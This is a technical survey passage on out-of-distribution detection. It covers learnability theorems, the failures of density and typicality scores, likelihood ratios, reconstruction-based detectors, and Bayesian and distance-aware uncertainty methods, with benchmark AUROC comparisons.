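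Rules that accept one interval of the number line and flag everything outside it have a VC dimension of 2. They can split any two points in all four ways, but given three points, they can't accept the outer two and flag the middle one. Suppose ID inputs are 1 or 3 with equal probability, and every OOD input is 2. The ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, but no interval separates them. Accepting everything from 1 to 3 has a risk of π and accepting only 1 has a risk of (1 − π)/2, so which is better again depends on π. The theorem also requires that each input is flagged by at least one rule and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Intervals satisfy both conditions. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension too, though a very large one.

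Garov and Chaudhuri show that allowing rules of unlimited capacity doesn't help either. Suppose the training inputs seem to fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. After n examples, the learner can't rule out a gap much narrower than 1/n, and all the OOD inputs may lie in that gap. A learner that accepts the whole interval misses them, while one that flags every stretch that could contain a gap flags nearly everything. They prove that no learning rule keeps its expected risk below π(1 − π) on all separated domains. When π, the share of OOD inputs, is 20%, this bound is 0.16, only slightly below the 0.20 risk of accepting every input. Their proof also provides a counterexample, with a VC dimension of 1, to Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a family of finite VC dimension contains a perfect rule for every domain.

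### Assumptions that make detection learnable

The same theory contains positive results, and they rest on conditions that a designer can at least discuss.

Detection is learnable if the set of possible inputs is finite, the ID and OOD inputs never coincide, and the family contains almost every possible rule. A learner can then accept exact copies of its training examples and flag everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as it sees more of the possible ID inputs. The theorem covers digital images, which form a finite set, but there are about 10^7398 possible color images of CIFAR-10's size, far too many for a learner to rely on exact repeats.

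Fang and colleagues also show that, with finitely many possible inputs, a large enough network using MSP or the energy score can satisfy the theorem, and they offer this as theoretical support for those scores. This support is limited because the theorem guarantees only that some algorithm could choose weights that make the score work. Ordinary training on cats and dogs might not choose them.

The compatibility condition is more useful. It requires that, for each ID distribution on the list, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate in the family, whichever listed OOD distribution is paired with it. In the example with a, b and c, no rule meets the condition, because a rule must accept b to minimize false alarms and flag b to minimize misses. If the OOD inputs could only be c or d, a rule that accepts only a and b would meet it.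 When inputs are bounded and the list contains finitely many ID distributions, detection is learnable if and only if this condition holds. The excess risk then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, which is about as fast as in ordinary learning.

Fang and colleagues defend the finite list by arguing that researchers design algorithms around a finite number of ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That seems fair for a benchmark, but a hospital's scans may not match any distribution on a list drawn up beforehand. The designer also still has to specify which OOD distributions are possible to find the compatible rule.

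Another positive result assumes that ID and OOD inputs together cover a known region, without holes or sharp peaks. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if a family of finite capacity contains a perfect rule. The ID data provide information about the OOD data because any part of the region without ID inputs must contain OOD inputs.

The case closest to practice is far-OOD detection, in which every OOD input lies more than some distance τ from every possible ID input. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can be learnable for images when the OOD images differ clearly from the ID images in both label and style. If the inputs also lie in a closed and bounded space and the ID classes are learnable, a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples converges to the best result. They expect that no algorithm will work universally, and they leave open whether near-OOD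 detection is feasible.

Garov and Chaudhuri answer part of that question by relaxing the definition of learnability. The usual definition requires that the designer can fix the number of training examples in advance for all domains. Their definition, non-uniform learnability, lets the algorithm draw as many examples as the particular distribution requires, provided that it eventually stops.

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may vary | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
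|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than τ apart | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or the OOD density is smooth | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, the ID region is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

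In the τ case, the algorithm accepts any input within τ of a training example. No OOD input lies that close, so it never accepts one. The smooth case allows the ID and OOD regions to touch, so it covers some near-OOD problems. "Smooth" means that the density can't change faster than a known rate. An OOD density that is zero at every ID input must therefore stay small nearby, so a small ball around each training example contains few OOD inputs.

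These guarantees can require a very large number of training examples. Suppose ID inputs fill a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.5. Covering even half of the cube with balls of radius τ takes more than 10^69 training examples. Real images don't fill their space so evenly, which is presumably why distance-based detectors work with far fewer. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties that the worst case lacks.

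### Every score has a blind spot

The results so far concern learning from a finite sample. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead assume that the designer knows the ID distribution exactly. They prove that even then, for any score there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than chance.

The proof relies on the fact that a score reduces each input to a single number, so many different inputs share the same score. An adversary can start with the ID distribution and move probability between inputs with equal scores, which creates a different distribution of inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores. If OOD inputs come from this new distribution, the detector flags the same share of OOD inputs as of ID inputs at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5.

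For example, suppose ID inputs follow a standard two-dimensional normal distribution and the score is their density, which depends only on distance from the center. OOD inputs are then made by moving every point onto one diagonal line without changing its distance from the center. The difference is obvious in a plot, but the density scores are unchanged. A score that measured distance from the diagonal would detect nearly every OOD point, but it would miss other kinds of outliers.

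The theorem guarantees only that such OOD distributions exist, and a deployed system may never meet inputs that resemble them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify which OOD distributions they care about before comparing scores, since each score does better on some only by doing worse on others.

### A perfect density is not a perfect detector

A density model estimates p(x), the density of the ID distribution at x, instead of learning to tell cats from dogs, and the detector flags inputs where p(x) is low. Li and colleagues object that this method, though it seems to avoid the faults of classifiers, also replaces the question of whether an input is OOD with a different one, because p(x) is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

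The two normal distributions used earlier, N(0,1) for ID inputs and N(2,1) for OOD inputs, show the cost. The best detector flags high values of x. A perfect model of the ID density flags values far from zero in either direction, because p(x) is the same at x and −x. Its AUROC is

Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² ≈ 0.855

against the attainable 0.92. That is no better than the network that kept only the absolute value of x, although the density model has the sign available. It ignores the sign because nothing in the ID data suggests that OOD inputs lie on the right.

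A wrong model of the ID data can detect OOD inputs better than the correct one. Li and colleagues consider models of the form N(μ,1) and note that detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity, where the model describes the ID data infinitely badly. With μ = −1, the AUROC is already 0.919. But shifting the model this way requires assuming where the OOD inputs are. If they follow N(−2,1) instead, the shifted model's AUROC drops to exactly 0.5, while the correct model still scores 0.855.

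Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with images. They used a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true ID distribution, so that they knew its density exactly, and partly trained a second model on 40,000 samples from it. The second model fitted the ID data worse than the true density did, but it was better at separating ID data from photographs of celebrities' faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

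### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give a further reason to distrust p(x). The same object can have many numerical descriptions, and its density changes with the description. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates on the number line, then

density of z = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f stretches the line and rises where f compresses it, although x and z carry the same information. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a sound detector should give the same verdict in any coordinates, but verdicts based on density scores can change with the coordinates.

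In the example with two normal distributions, replacing x by z = Φ(x) spreads the ID inputs evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Every ID input then has density 1, and the AUROC of the perfect density score drops from 0.855 to 0.5. Le Lan and Dinh prove that if a density is positive throughout a convex space, some choice of coordinates makes it equal to almost any positive continuous score. A designer could therefore get any AUROC from 0.08 to 0.92 in this example without changing the data. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ID input and an outlier while the overall distribution stays the same. Training a network to map its inputs to a standard normal distribution is therefore not enough to make their densities meaningful.

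Even ordinary coordinates can make a detector fail. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image made mostly of slightly varying black pixels, with a few white ones that look like the anomalies. The black pixels are a thousand times as common but spread over a thousand times the volume of color space, so the two groups have the same density. The density score flags a particular shade of dark gray instead of white.

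The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh add that scoring by p(x) amounts to using a likelihood ratio in which the OOD density is uniform. Scoring by p(x) therefore assumes that the outliers are uniformly distributed in whichever coordinates were chosen.

Zhang and colleagues reply that this argument works only where the two distributions overlap. If OOD inputs are impossible under the ID distribution, their true density is zero in any coordinates, and a perfect density model detects all of them. They think this is true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since one would never expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight normally distributed noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions.

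That answer is mathematically correct, but the objection about coordinates still holds in practice, because trained models don't produce the zeros that the guarantee for p(x) relies on. Even in theory, a trace of noise would remove those zeros and the guarantee with them. The noise would hardly affect the best attainable error on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because the likelihood ratio would still separate nearly every image.

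### Choosing the other half of the ratio

If the ratio is the right score, a detector needs an estimate of the OOD density. Researchers have used a model trained on perturbed copies of the ID images, a general-purpose image compressor, and a model of a broad collection of photographs. Dividing the ID density by such a background density can cancel whatever makes all simple images look probable. Zhang and colleagues note that each ratio is optimal if its background matches the real OOD distribution and less powerful if it doesn't.

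*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods which use perturbed images as artificial outliers fail on certain OOD datasets. It proposes a likelihood-ratio score computed from a single generative model, with no artificial outliers or extra training, and reports that this score is more robust to variation in the images. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the score must also fail on some outliers, though these may not be in the datasets that matter to a given user.

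### Typical inputs and probable inputs

Another proposal keeps the density model and changes the test. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but samples almost never land near it. Their distance from the origin is nearly always between 29 and 34. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests accepting an input only if it belongs to the model's typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall. For a single input, the score is in effect

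|log p(x) − average log p over the ID data|

so the detector flags inputs that are suspiciously probable as well as those that are improbable. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the difference between the typical set and the region of high density, and report success with a test of their own.

The typicality test worked on many of the dataset pairs on which plain density had failed. But its results on the same pair varied drastically between generative models, and the paper that introduced the test lists this among its failures.

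The theoretical case for typicality is weak. Li and colleagues ask why length should be the property that makes a point typical. The average of a point's 1,000 coordinates is nearly always close to zero. By that measure the origin looks ordinary, and a point whose coordinates all equal 1 looks extremely odd, although its length is typical. Zhang and colleagues consider a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set excludes the all-heads sequence, but swapping it in for one of the 75-head sequences gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so "small but very probable" doesn't single out the typical set. Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. When ID inputs fill an interval evenly, every point in it has exactly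 the average log density, and the test accepts them all.

### Why trained generative models fail

Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 often assign higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and models trained on photographs of clothing do the same for handwritten digits. A detector that flags low-density images then does worse than chance. If typicality explains this, house numbers have a high density under the true ID distribution but occupy so little volume that they never appear in samples. Zhang and colleagues think instead that the models estimate the density wrongly.

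A model can be very wrong about house numbers and still produce convincing animals, because the error can involve very little probability, as a calculation like theirs shows. Suppose a million ID images each have a probability of 10⁻⁶, and a model moves 0.01% of the total probability onto 100 OOD images. Each OOD image now has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each ID image has slightly less. Only one generated image in 10,000 is OOD, and the average negative log-likelihood on ID data, a standard measure of fit where lower is better, rises from 13.8155 to 13.8156. But every OOD image is more probable than every ID image, so a detector that uses probability as its score has an AUROC of zero.

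This can happen when the OOD images occupy a much smaller volume than the ID images. Zhang and colleagues consider that plausible for house numbers and digits, since far fewer combinations of pixels make a smooth image than a textured one. They also trained a model with an added penalty on the probability of OOD images, and it fit the ID data no worse. Models that fit equally well and avoid the mistake evidently exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them. However, the designer needs OOD images to apply the penalty.

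On this account, the typicality test works because it corrects for a known bias in the models, which assign too much probability to certain OOD images. The test detects these images by flagging unusually high values.

Li and colleagues tested in three experiments whether a better model of the ID data makes a better detector. In the first, they fitted a normal distribution to each ImageNet class in the features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then moved the shared covariance matrix step by step from its measured value toward the identity matrix, which ignores how much each direction varies. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as the fit to the ID data worsened.

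In the second, they trained RealNVP models of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. RealNVP is a normalizing flow, a generative model that computes exact densities through a chain of invertible steps. The worst-fitting models detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, models that fit better had lower AUROCs.

The third experiment used the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet that learns to remove noise from images. Its training loss on an image gives an approximate bound on the image's likelihood. Used as an OOD score, this loss worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. When Li and colleagues added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately even though it had not trained on any. They attribute this to the model's design, which favors low-level patterns of pixels over the meaning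 of an image.

These results show that practitioners shouldn't choose a generative model for detection by how well it fits. They don't settle whether the problem is using p(x) to detect outliers or estimating it badly, because none of these models is perfect. The flow and the diffusion model could have exactly the small errors that Zhang and colleagues describe. Only examples with a known true density, such as the one with two normal distributions, separate the problem of using p(x) from estimation error, and those examples involve overlap.

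Li and colleagues have another argument that applies even if the model is perfect. If an ID dataset contains 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common, a model that captures each breed's frequency will treat any dog as 100 times more OOD-like than any cat. For a user who wants to find other animals, the model should describe only the categories "dog" and "cat". The right level of detail depends on what the user means by OOD, which cannot be learned from the ID images.

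### Detectors that reconstruct the input

In response, most detectors built on diffusion models don't use the likelihood. Two designs from 2023 damage the input and use the model to repair it. One adds noise and then removes it, and the other blanks out part of the image and fills it in. A model trained only on ID images should make the repaired image look more like those images, so a large difference between the original and the repaired version counts as a sign of OOD.

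This avoids the problem of coordinates in p(x), but it replaces one assumption with two. The model must repair OOD inputs badly, and the designer's measure of difference must detect the bad repair. The Diffusion Transformer violates the first assumption on textures, which it repairs accurately. Other reconstruction detectors might still work on textures, since the outcome also depends on how much the image is damaged and how the images are compared.

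The second assumption matters in medical imaging. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used generative models to find the parts of scans that had caused a liver-segmentation system to fail. On abdominal CT scans, a new distance between the original and the reconstruction worked better than the usual mean squared error. The models also showed where the anomaly was in the image, which a single OOD score can't do. In that setting the designers had a fairly good idea of what an anomaly would look like, such as a feature absent from the training scans.

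Even detectors with no explicit OOD distribution rely on assumptions about the outliers. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) study detectors that reshape a network's features before scoring them, for instance by cutting off very large activations. They specify an ID and an OOD distribution for the features, then compute the reshaping that best separates the two while discarding irrelevant information. Different OOD distributions lead to different reshapings, several of which resemble existing methods. Setting small activations to zero suits heavy-tailed OOD features, where extreme values are fairly common. Cutting off large activations goes with stronger compression, which noisier OOD data require.

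Mondal and colleagues derived a new reshaping function from this theory and compared it with other detectors on standard benchmarks that include both semantic and covariate shifts. It was the only one of the 21 methods to rank in the top three for every dataset and network tested. A single assumption about OOD features can evidently work for a wide range of benchmark datasets, although the impossibility theorems rule out an assumption that works for every possible dataset.

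## The view that Bayesian uncertainty can reveal unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian methods also assume that models which fit the training data equally well will disagree about inputs unlike it. A finite dataset leaves many settings of a network's weights plausible. These settings give similar answers on the training data because they all fit it, but they may disagree elsewhere. A developer can keep many of them and use their disagreement as an OOD score, without needing any OOD examples.

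Formally, the developer chooses a prior p(θ), a distribution over the weights θ before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior p(θ | D), which favors weights that fit the data and were plausible to begin with. The prediction for an input x is then an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs an input through one network several times, each time with a random part of it switched off. The Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network.

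The case for averaging over several networks starts from the fact that a single network is unreliable. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, found that networks trained on the same data can be certain about an OOD input, uncertain about it or anything in between. One network's confidence on such an input is therefore close to arbitrary, but the variation between networks helps identify the input as unfamiliar.

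### Splitting the uncertainty of a prediction

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is 0 bits when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels have half each. The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of the members' entropies + I

The average of the members' entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, I, is the epistemic part. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from learning which member was chosen.

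Suppose two networks have learned to distinguish automobiles from trucks. The table gives the probability each assigns to "truck" and the resulting entropies in bits.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred vehicle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A dog, and the networks disagree | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| A dog, and the networks agree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

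Maximum softmax probability (MSP) would flag the blurred vehicle, although it is in-distribution (ID). The epistemic part of the vehicle's uncertainty is zero, so a detector that uses this part accepts the vehicle and does not mistake an ambiguous input for an unfamiliar one, as ordinary classifiers can. The detector also flags the dog when the networks disagree. When both networks confidently classify the dog as a truck, neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric part is large, so the detector accepts the dog.

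That last case is the main weakness of ensembles. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, point out that an ensemble inherits any mistake that all its members make. Members usually share an architecture, a dataset and a training objective, so if the objective doesn't require one network to learn what distinguishes dogs from trucks, it doesn't require the others to either. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) partly defends ensembles by showing that, in its experiments, the randomness of training, which ensembles capture, contributed more to epistemic uncertainty than the random selection of training examples. But neither source of variation changes what the training objective requires the networks to learn.

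The two parts of the entropy also constrain each other. If both networks are completely certain, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part can only be 0 bits or 1 bit. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) derives such a dependence for predictions with low aleatoric uncertainty and suggests it may explain why the two parts are hard to separate in practice.

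### Which measure of disagreement to use

Mutual information is one of several ways to measure disagreement. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared it with two others in December 2025. One is the average squared difference between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's. The other looks only at top labels, and is zero whenever all members rank the same class first. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on three OOD datasets, including Places365, a collection of photographs of places. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations:

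| AUROC of mutual information | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.835 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.845 | 0.863 | 0.865 |

The squared difference trailed by only 0.004 to 0.013, and the top-label measure by 0.037 to 0.134. The choice of measure could matter far more with a network trained on ImageNet. On SVHN, dropout scored 0.969 with mutual information and 0.580 with the squared difference.

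Hofman and colleagues caution that these rankings depend on both the measure and the kind of shift in the benchmark, and they cite Li and colleagues on the gap between what such signals measure and whether an input is OOD. Their comparison includes no ordinary score such as MSP, so it helps a developer choose a measure of disagreement but not decide whether to use disagreement at all.

### Confidence far from the training data

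Ordinary networks can be highly confident about inputs far from their training data, a fault that seemed especially suited to a Bayesian remedy. Most networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to prove that confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the data in almost every direction.

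When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the logits change at constant rates, so the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps growing unless two classes have exactly the same slopes. If the gap between two classes is 0.5α, the top probability rises from 0.62 at α = 1 to 0.99995 at α = 20. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to calibrate confidence, only delays this rise.

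In a radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, each unit responds less the farther an input lies from the unit's center. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network's predictions become nearly uniform far from the training data. They also note that the ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be scaled.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses overconfidence with a Laplace approximation. This method uses the trained weights as the mean of a normal distribution and takes the covariance from the curvature of the training objective. In directions where the objective rises steeply around the trained weights, the data constrain the weights tightly and the variance is small. The approximation can cover the whole network or only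 its last layer.

For two classes and a last layer with trained weights w and covariance C, the usual logit wᵀe(x) becomes approximately

z(x) = wᵀe(x) / √(1 + (π/8) e(x)ᵀ C e(x))

and the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−|z(x)|)). Far from the data, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to the features, so z levels off and the confidence stops short of 1. The predicted label doesn't change, because z has the same sign as the original logit.

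How far the limiting confidence falls below 1 depends on the covariance of the weights. With a single feature and a weight of mean 1, the limit is 0.69 if the weight's standard deviation is 2, 0.96 if it is 0.5, and 0.9999999 if it is 0.1. The last value satisfies the theorem but is too close to 1 to flag an unfamiliar input.

The proof covers two classes and inputs that are sufficiently far away. It has no bearing on a dog that looks somewhat like a truck. The experiments with more classes have the same pattern. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Kristiadi and colleagues compared the top probability of an ordinary network with that of the same network after a last-layer Laplace approximation:

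| AUROC | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, scaled up 2,000 times | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.919 | 0.927 |

The approximation solved the problem that the theorem describes but barely affected the others. Average confidence on SVHN fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the ranking of ID and OOD inputs, and therefore the AUROC, hardly changed. The last-layer version sometimes failed even on the scaled noise. For a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, it scored 0.096 on this noise, and raising the score to 0.973 required an approximation over all layers.

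The prior also had to be tuned. A wider prior lowers confidence on all inputs, including ID ones, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose its width to keep predictions good on ID images and uncertain on images of random noise. Using noise images this way is a mild form of training on outliers, which other researchers take much further.

### What happens as ID data accumulate

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach by considering what happens with unlimited data. As ID examples accumulate, the posterior narrows until the model is certain of its parameters, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input. If this uncertainty were the right measure of being OOD, no inputs would then be OOD. But an image of an airplane is still OOD for a network trained on cats and dogs, however many of them it has seen.

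They illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, fitted a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and varied the number of training examples. With more ID data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, though a developer would normally expect more data to help. Detection performance approached that of the same layer with a single best setting of its weights.

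The formula of Kristiadi and colleagues predicts much the same result. The standard deviation of a weight that the data constrain shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. With a hundred times more data, the standard deviation in the one-feature example would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the cap on far-away confidence would rise from 0.96 to practically 1. In the experiment, detection fell toward the level of an ordinary network but not below it, so the extra data removed only the benefit of being Bayesian.

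The argument assumes that ID data eventually determine every parameter, which need not be true. Consider a classifier with logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and independent N(0,1) priors on both weights. If x₂ is zero for every ID input, the data contain no information about w₂. Its posterior is still N(0,1) after a billion examples, while w₁ has become almost certain. An OOD input with x₂ = 3 then has a logit with a standard deviation of at least 3, so epistemic uncertainty flags it regardless of how much ID data there is, but does not flag an OOD input with x₂ = 0.

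The argument refutes the general claim that being OOD is the same as having high epistemic uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty could still detect OOD inputs for a particular model and prior. The experiment tested it in an unfavorable case. A linear layer has few weights, and features from a network trained on a thousand classes probably vary in almost every direction even within three of those classes, so the data leave little uncertainty about the weights.

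An ensemble may also fail to capture uncertainty that the exact posterior retains. In the example, the training data do not affect w₂, but weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights toward zero, shrinks it in every member. The members' predictions then do not depend on x₂ and agree with one another, although the posterior for w₂ is as wide as the prior.

### The prior decides where models disagree

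If uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior, better approximations of the posterior won't necessarily improve detection. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue this by considering exact inference. They start with a thought experiment with two hypotheses, g and h, which give different answers for every input. A little data from a limited region can establish that g is right, and all epistemic uncertainty then disappears, even in regions with no data.

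For real networks they rely on a mathematical correspondence. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, a suitable prior over its weights turns into a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which exact inference is possible. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies the process by stating how closely the function's values at two inputs vary together. With the RBF kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

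only the distance between the inputs matters. After one noiseless observation at zero, the variance of the function at x is 1 − exp(−x²/l²). It is zero at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of l and almost 1 at 3l. With many observations, the variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the ID density, so high uncertainty does indicate an unfamiliar input. (Strictly, RBF functions are so smooth that unlimited data on an interval would determine them everywhere, and the argument of Li and colleagues would apply after all. With realistic amounts of data, uncertainty at a distance remains.)

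The kernel of a ReLU network depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The uncertainty it produces is not tied to the density of the training data, and an even simpler model shows why. Let f(x) = wx with a N(0,1) prior on w, and take 100 observations at x = 1 with noise of variance 1. The posterior variance of f(x) is then x²/101. This is zero at x = 0, where there are no observations, and 1/101 at x = 1, where all of them are. The inference is exact, and this behavior comes entirely from the assumption that the line passes through zero.

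D'Angelo and Henning sampled the posterior of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation, and found that the networks behaved like their infinite counterparts in two-dimensional examples. They also applied an infinitely wide ReLU network to pairs of MNIST digits and found an ID digit with much higher uncertainty than an image of clothing. They had picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain item of clothing, so the comparison shows that the two groups' uncertainties overlap but doesn't measure how often.

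A developer could try to choose a prior that behaves well away from the data. Some network designs have kernels that resemble the RBF kernel, and some methods fit a prior over weights to a desired prior over functions. Those fitting methods require the developer to list the region of inputs where the two priors should match, which comes close to specifying the OOD inputs. The comparison with density also weakens as the number of input dimensions grows, and images have thousands of dimensions.

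D'Angelo and Henning add that a prior which is good for detection can be bad for prediction. They fitted data from a periodic function with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, because it encoded the fact that the function repeats. For the same reason, its predictions were also confident far outside the range of the training data. If the pattern does repeat there, that confidence is justified and the predictions are correct, but an OOD detector based on the model's uncertainty would miss all of these unfamiliar inputs.

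### Making uncertainty follow distance

Some researchers therefore build the desired behavior into the network. Liu, Padhy and colleagues ask what a model should predict if the labels of OOD inputs could be anything. No amount of ID data can reveal those labels, so the safest policy is to prepare for the worst case. For K classes, the best prediction under common measures of error is

p(y | x) = P(ID | x) · p_ID(y | x) + P(OOD | x) · 1/K

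The model should use what it has learned on ID inputs and assign every class equal probability on OOD inputs. This partly answers the argument from unlimited data, because a model that follows this rule stays uncertain about airplanes however many cats and dogs it is trained on. But the rule requires P(ID | x), which is what an OOD detector is supposed to estimate. Liu, Padhy and colleagues replace this probability with distance from the training data.

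Their method, SNGP, first appeared in Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. It changes a single network in two places. A Gaussian process replaces the last layer, so that uncertainty rises as features move away from those of the training data. Spectral normalization limits how much each hidden layer can stretch distances. In a residual network, where each block adds a correction to its input, small corrections can't cancel the input, so distinct inputs keep distinct features:

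L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ U · d(x, x′)

Here d measures distance between inputs, and L and U are positive constants. The lower bound addresses feature collapse, in which a network maps an OOD input to the same features as ID inputs, as in Li and colleagues' example of dogs and cats. In a two-dimensional example, the network remained confident in regions without data unless it had both changes.

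Mukhoti and colleagues dropped the Gaussian process. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization, fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and uses the resulting density as the OOD score. They count this as epistemic uncertainty because it behaves as such uncertainty should: an unfamiliar input has low density, which rises once similar inputs join the training data. In construction it is a close relative of the Mahalanobis score. They tested it with a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs:

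| AUROC | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU roughly matches an ensemble with about a fifth of the computation. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, the best method removes about a quarter of the ordinary network's error, which is useful but leaves most of it. SNGP did worse than the ordinary network when CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset and Tiny ImageNet the OOD one, scoring 0.789 against 0.815.

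For the ensemble, total entropy beat mutual information on two of the three datasets, although it includes aleatoric uncertainty, which in theory should only make detection worse. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so a score that confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity seldom does worse on them. When they added ambiguous digits to MNIST, a single network's entropy could no longer separate the digits from images of clothing, but DDU's density still could.

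Distance-aware methods still need a distance that reflects meaningful differences between inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues define theirs this way, so for two sentences it would measure the difference in meaning rather than the number of edits between them. Spectral normalization can preserve only the distances that the inputs already have, and two photographs of cats may differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a cat and one of a dog. Features that keep more information also keep more of the irrelevant directions that weaken a distance score.

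### Disagreement in large models

Ensembles face another difficulty as networks grow. Suppose each network independently gives a dog a 0.9 or a 0.1 probability of being a truck, with equal odds. Any two networks disagree half the time. If we average the networks in groups of 100, nearly every average lies between 0.42 and 0.58, so the groups almost agree even though the individual networks disagree as much as before. Kirsch (2024) calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* and demonstrates it with 24 ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups got larger, mutual information between them on SVHN images fell toward zero and AUROC slowly declined.

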